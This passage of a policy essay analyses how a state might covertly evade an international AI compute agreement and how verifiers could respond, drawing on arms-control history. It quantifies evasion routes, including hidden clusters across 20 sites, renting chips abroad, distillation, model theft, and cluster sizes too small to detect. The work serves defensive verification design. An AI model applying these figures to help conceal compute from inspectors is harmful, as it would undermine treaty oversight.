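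Every detectability figure is an assumption, so the ranking is only as reliable as those assumptions. Distillation is the hardest to detect, and the open use of declared chips has the largest payoff. Renting ranks first overall because it provides a large training run without the cost of chips and a building.

Suppose the state combines three routes by hiding 100,000 H100e at 20 sites, improving a freely available model by distillation, and having a secret team develop better methods. The gains from each route alone add up to 18 months. The plan assumes a combined gain of 30 months, because the researchers can test their ideas on the hidden cluster and use the best ones in a large training run.

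If the risks are independent, the chance of detection is

1 − (0.60 × 0.90 × 0.85) ≈ 54%

The plan costs $3.2 billion and would probably fail, but its overall value of 4.1 is still higher than that of any route used alone. The verifier could find it through chip sales records, suspicious requests to an AI provider, missing researchers or an informant at any of the sites. If one good security service hid all three parts equally well, the chance of detection could be as low as 40%, and the value would rise to 10.

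Adding more routes doesn't always help. If the state also stole a model and gained another six months, the chance of detection would rise to 68% and the overall value would fall to 0.2. The theft would have to add about 18 months to justify the risk it creates for the rest of the project. A capable cheater would probably skip the theft unless it could steal the model long before the rest of the project began.

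A few changes to the assumptions are enough to put a different route first.

| Change | Best choice | Overall value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Combined plan | 4.1 |
| The three parts gain only 18 months together | Rent chips abroad | 2.2 |
| A failed attempt costs 24 months instead of 12 | Distill a stronger model | 0.3 |
| The chance of a timely response to open cheating is 40% instead of 70% | Openly use all declared chips | 9.6 |

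The combined plan is the best option only if its parts strengthen each other. If its payoff is below about 26 months, renting is better. No published study measures how much the parts of a covert project strengthen each other, so this is the most important unknown in comparing separate and combined routes.

For open cheating, the most important factor is whether other governments respond in time. Using all declared chips becomes the cheating state's best choice when the chance of a timely response falls below about 55%. A growing stock of permitted compute ("dry tinder") could push the chance below that level by leaving other governments less time to act, even if the verifier remains just as able to find hidden chips.

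## How should a finished catalog be used, and how can it mislead?

The ranking for the invented state shows which routes would tempt a cheater, but a government deciding whether to sign an agreement also needs to know how much undetected cheating it can tolerate. Arms control negotiators have had a standard for this since the Cold War.

### Effective verification

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that American officials in the 1970s called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were confident of detecting any militarily significant violation in time to offset it. The Reagan administration preferred "effective verification", which also covered smaller violations that might need a political response. In practice the two standards were very similar.

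Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, quotes the American negotiator Paul Nitze's definition of effective verification. If the other side broke the treaty in a militarily significant way, the United States should find out in time to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". Secretary of State James Baker later added that verification should detect patterns of marginal violations.

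How much a violation matters depends on what the parties may legally have. In Ford's 2009 example, China had perhaps 200 to 300 nuclear weapons, so secretly making material for 30 more would not have upset the balance. In a country with no nuclear weapons, material for one or two would matter a great deal. Likewise, 100,000 hidden chips matter less if rivals can openly use millions for AI development than if everyone else has stopped developing AI.

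To apply the standard to the state that hides 100,000 H100e at 20 sites, suppose the state needs 12 months to prepare the sites and one month to train a model, and the verifier has a 50% chance per year of finding the project. The chance of finding it before training ends is 53%. If governments then need three months to confirm the finding and act, the verifier has to find the project within ten months, and the chance falls to 44%. Raising that chance to 90% would require a yearly detection chance of 94%. On these assumptions, verification would not be effective against this route.

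Three months may also be optimistic. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Gleason (2024), in a study of arms control in space, recounts that the United States raised concerns about Russian compliance in May 2013, judged Russia to be in violation in July 2014 and withdrew only in August 2019. A cheating state that needed 13 months to get its model would have had it for about five years by then. Late discovery would still help, because inspectors could seize the chips the state needs to run the model widely.

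### Setting thresholds

Negotiators also have to decide how small a violation the verifier must catch. Koopmanschap and Barten define a policy's "enforcement breaking point" as the threshold at which a violation needs too little compute for the policy to work. They find that as the compute needed shrinks, searches for hidden data centers fail well before chip tracking or the monitoring of known sites does.

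They list four proposed agreements whose limits on training runs range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows the smallest cluster that could reach each level in a year at 40% utilization. The last column applies their findings about sites that nobody has tried to hide.

| Limit on a training run | Smallest cluster that reaches it in a year | How easily outsiders could find the site |
|---|---|---|
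| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 H100e | Fairly easily |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 H100e | Less reliably; just below the size at which detection becomes much harder |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 H100e | With difficulty; its cooling equipment looks ordinary |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 H100e | Hardly at all; it fits in a 12-meter container |

A lower limit also gives the verifier many more places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, enough to power about 10,000 H100e. The same source estimates 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

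A high limit is easier to enforce but allows more dangerous models. At the past rate of algorithmic progress, it would also have to move down one row of the table about every two years. Negotiators can start by asking how large a training run would give a cheater a significant advantage. If a cluster too small to find could complete that run, the agreement has to rely on other methods, such as chip tracking.

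### Displacement between routes

Closing the cheater's best route achieves little if the next best is nearly as good. In the invented ranking, renting chips abroad was worth 2.2 months to the cheater and distillation was worth 1.5. If better checks by cloud providers raised the chance of catching a renter from 40% to 70%, the value of renting would fall to −5.0 months. But the cheater could switch to distillation and lose only 0.7 months. Criminologists call this switch "displacement."

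The benefit of a new check is therefore how much it lowers the value of the cheater's best available option, and analysts have to recalculate the ranking after each new check. The table covers the four single routes that were worth using, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Route | Value to the cheater | Assumed chance of detection | Chance at which the route stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
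| Rent chips abroad | 2.2 months | 40% | 49% |
| Distill a stronger model | 1.5 months | 10% | 20% |
| Do secret research on a few chips | 0.7 months | 15% | 19% |
| Steal model weights | 0.6 months | 30% | 33% |

Raising these four chances by about 3 to 10 percentage points each would deter the cheater from using any of these routes alone, and would do more than the 30-point improvement for renting. Scher and Thiergart also argue that weak measures can be useful in combination. But the plan that combined hidden sites, distillation and secret research would still be worth about 1.1 months, so the verifier would also have to raise the chance of finding the sites from 40% to about 44%. Analysts would need to check other combinations too.

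Blocking one route rarely shifts all cheating to another, because a state may lack the skills for the next route or find it too slow. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* concludes that the feasibility of underwater sites depends largely on the alternatives. At present, a disguised industrial building is much easier. If inspectors gained the right to enter any suspicious building or mine at short notice, a cheater would have more reason to consider underwater sites. Analysts should therefore keep low-ranked routes in the catalog. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* leaves out the least promising verification mechanisms it considered, so readers can't easily reconsider them if conditions change.

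### Inspections and preparations

A ranking also helps a verifier decide where to send inspectors, since a treaty may permit few visits. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, according to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts. With a similar quota, the verifier of an AI agreement could use most visits on sites that would suit several ways of cheating and choose the rest at random. If it always followed the ranking, a cheater who guessed the order would know which sites were safe from inspection.

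Investigators can also look beyond data centers. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring chip repair businesses and having authorities pose as buyers or sellers of smuggled chips.

Some checks have to be ready when the agreement starts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the parties track every new chip from then on, the verifier needs to search for hidden capacity only at the beginning. They cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million, which is still a lot. Governments should therefore start tracing past sales well before they sign.

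Harack and colleagues argue that research and policy changes made now could reduce the cost and security risks of verification later. If a method for checking certain chips isn't ready in time, the owners could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project team gives another reason to begin early. Covert projects would be much more worrying if a deal started after AI had begun to greatly accelerate AI research.

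### When to update the catalog

Each entry should have a date and a list of events that would make its estimates obsolete. The table lists suggested events for the main routes.

| Event | Entries to revise |
|---|---|
| Developers train a leading model across many distant sites | Hidden data centers; chips rented from several providers; inference-only sites |
| A new company or country starts making advanced chips or high-bandwidth memory | Secret production; every route that sales records might reveal |
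| Developers train large models efficiently on gaming cards | Uncounted chips, including the definition of a chip that owners must register |
| A company releases a free model that can do AI research | Algorithmic progress; distillation; the number of people a secret project needs |
| Factories mass-produce underwater capsules, or operators learn to repair servers inside them | Underwater sites |
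| The verifier discovers a violation or closes a route | Every other route available to the same cheater |

The catalog also needs regular reviews, perhaps every six months, to account for gradual changes such as more efficient chips. If the verifier discovers a route missing from the catalog, the analysts should look for the assumption that made them miss it. The agreement needs a quick way to change its thresholds and definitions, or a new estimate will have little effect.

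### Misleading conclusions

Analysts can give too much weight to a route because it is easy to imagine. According to the Congressional Research Service, some Americans in the 1970s and 1980s imagined elaborate Soviet schemes for exceeding treaty limits, and negotiators sought monitoring for the INF and START treaties that would expose such schemes. By 2002 relations had improved, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld saw no need for detailed verification in a new treaty with Russia. The political climate had probably changed more than the technical opportunities for cheating. To reduce this bias, analysts can record separately whether a route is possible and whether anyone has used a similar one. Smuggling chips through front companies would then be listed as well documented, and training a model underwater as untried.

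A long list of ways to cheat can also make any agreement look worthless. Gleason writes that the Reagan administration rejected limits on anti-satellite weapons mainly to protect its plans for missile defense in space, but publicly blamed the difficulty of verification. The preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification warns that arguments about verification often hide a dispute over whether arms control is worth having. The existence of a way to cheat is weak evidence that a cheater would succeed. Critics should also compare the agreement with having no agreement, which would let a rival build as many data centers as it liked.

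But concern about weak verification can be sincere. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* warns that governments may neglect other defenses if they don't understand how little a verifier can detect. A catalog that clearly states which routes the verifier would probably miss helps prevent this.

Precise figures can hide disagreement and guesswork. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain. A reader who saw only their estimates might not realize this. In the invented ranking, secret research comes just above theft, but raising the assumed chance of detecting the research from 15% to 16% would reverse the order. Analysts should put routes this close in the same broad group instead of ranking one above the other.

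Analysts may also assume that a rival thinks as they do. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project's plan argues that the plan relies on Chinese leaders coming to share its authors' fears. China already leads the United States in making batteries, electric cars and industrial robots, and its leaders may not consider a gap of several months in AI decisive. One of the plan's authors conceded that this would significantly weaken the case that China would want a deal.

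A catalog that misjudges the rival's goal might rank a secret race to superintelligence first when the rival only wants a better model for its armed forces, which it could get by theft or distillation. Separate teams could each rank the ways to cheat for a different goal, with help from specialists on the rival's politics.

### Who should compile it, and how much should they publish?

In the United States, intelligence agencies do much of the work of judging whether a treaty can be verified, including how a partner might evade it. They know what their own satellites and informants can detect, but they would need help from chip engineers and AI developers to assess an AI agreement.

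The compilers should also be independent of the negotiators. Ford describes a possible conflict of interest in 2009 over a proposed ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. The US government's verification experts reported to an official who would help negotiate the treaty and then have to tell Congress whether it was verifiable. Legislators can also commission their own assessment. A former Senate intelligence committee staff member, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy (2020), recalls drafting a classified report for senators on how well the United States could verify New START.

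An AI catalog could have a public version and a classified one. The public version would describe the kinds of cheating and their estimated costs and payoffs, without practical instructions. Publishing it would let outside experts correct mistakes, and a major power could work out most of it anyway. A company or small group would learn more from it than a state would, so the public version should leave out details that would mainly help them. The classified version would cover the verifier's blind spots, such as the smallest site its satellites can recognize, and how inspectors choose where to go.

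Secrecy can also make an accusation less convincing. The Heritage Foundation's *Russian Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* reports that the United States withheld details of Russia's alleged INF violation to protect its intelligence sources, and that Russian officials used the lack of detail to deny the violation. The parties to an AI agreement could decide in advance what evidence they would share, such as chip sales records and commercial satellite images.

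### A supervised "shadow" project

During a long halt, governments would become less and less certain of what a secret project could achieve. The MIRI team has discussed having international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project to find out, perhaps with only as many chips as they expect a covert project to have. The team compares this to the simulated attacks that companies use to test their security, but also to chasing a ghost off a cliff, and takes no firm position on it.

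A successful shadow project might create the system that the agreement is meant to prevent. The MIRI team argues that if international supervision could make such work safe, governments wouldn't need a halt. Real cheaters might steal the project's methods, and its staff could take what they learned to a secret project at home.

The result would also be hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many chips a covert project would have. A shadow team with 10,000 chips might fail where a real project with 500,000 would succeed.

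Governments could learn a lot from safer tests. They could give a team 10,000 chips and only the methods known in 2023, then measure how long it took to match a model from 2025. This would create no new capability, although the researchers couldn't entirely forget which later methods had worked. In another test, one team would hide a cluster of chips and a second would search for it. This would improve estimates of how easily a hidden cluster can be detected, without training a model. A full shadow project would be worth considering only if an important decision still depended on its result. Even then, it should stop at a level of capability the parties set in advance.

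### Who decides what the evidence means?

Leaders can use a catalog to judge how strong a piece of evidence is, but not to decide how to respond. The Congressional Research Service describes judging compliance as essentially political, because monitoring data nearly always leave some uncertainty. Gleason notes that a party can also break a treaty through misunderstanding, mistakes or a lack of resources. American officials therefore distinguish a "compliance concern" from a "violation" and a "material breach".

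Plan A shows how difficult such judgments could be. In its scenario, a Chinese company reports promising results in 2031 on AI that keeps learning as it works. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute goes to the two presidents, who bargain and threaten each other until they agree on a ban.

The critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that this is a contest of strength, not a decision procedure. Agreements normally include a narrower way to settle disputes, such as the World Trade Organization's system for trade. Without one, governments may refuse to sign a deal that lets a rival destroy much of their computing power. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar gives clear warning of a missile launch, whereas warnings about dangerous AI would come from experts who often disagree.

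One of the plan's authors replied that the team would welcome a better structure, and that openness with case-by-case bargaining would still improve significantly on the present situation. That answer is reasonable for disputes over published research, which governments can discuss for months, but much weaker for a suspected secret training run that could finish in one month. A better procedure will also be hard to negotiate if, as the critic expects, rules acceptable to the United States tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa.

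Governments may find it easier to agree on rules for collecting evidence than on rules for punishment. For each way of cheating in the catalog, they could specify which traces entitle a party to an inspection and set a deadline, in days, for the other side to allow it. An unnecessary inspection does limited harm, and the agreement could treat a refusal as a violation. Leaders would still have to decide how to respond, but they would have better evidence and more time to act on it.
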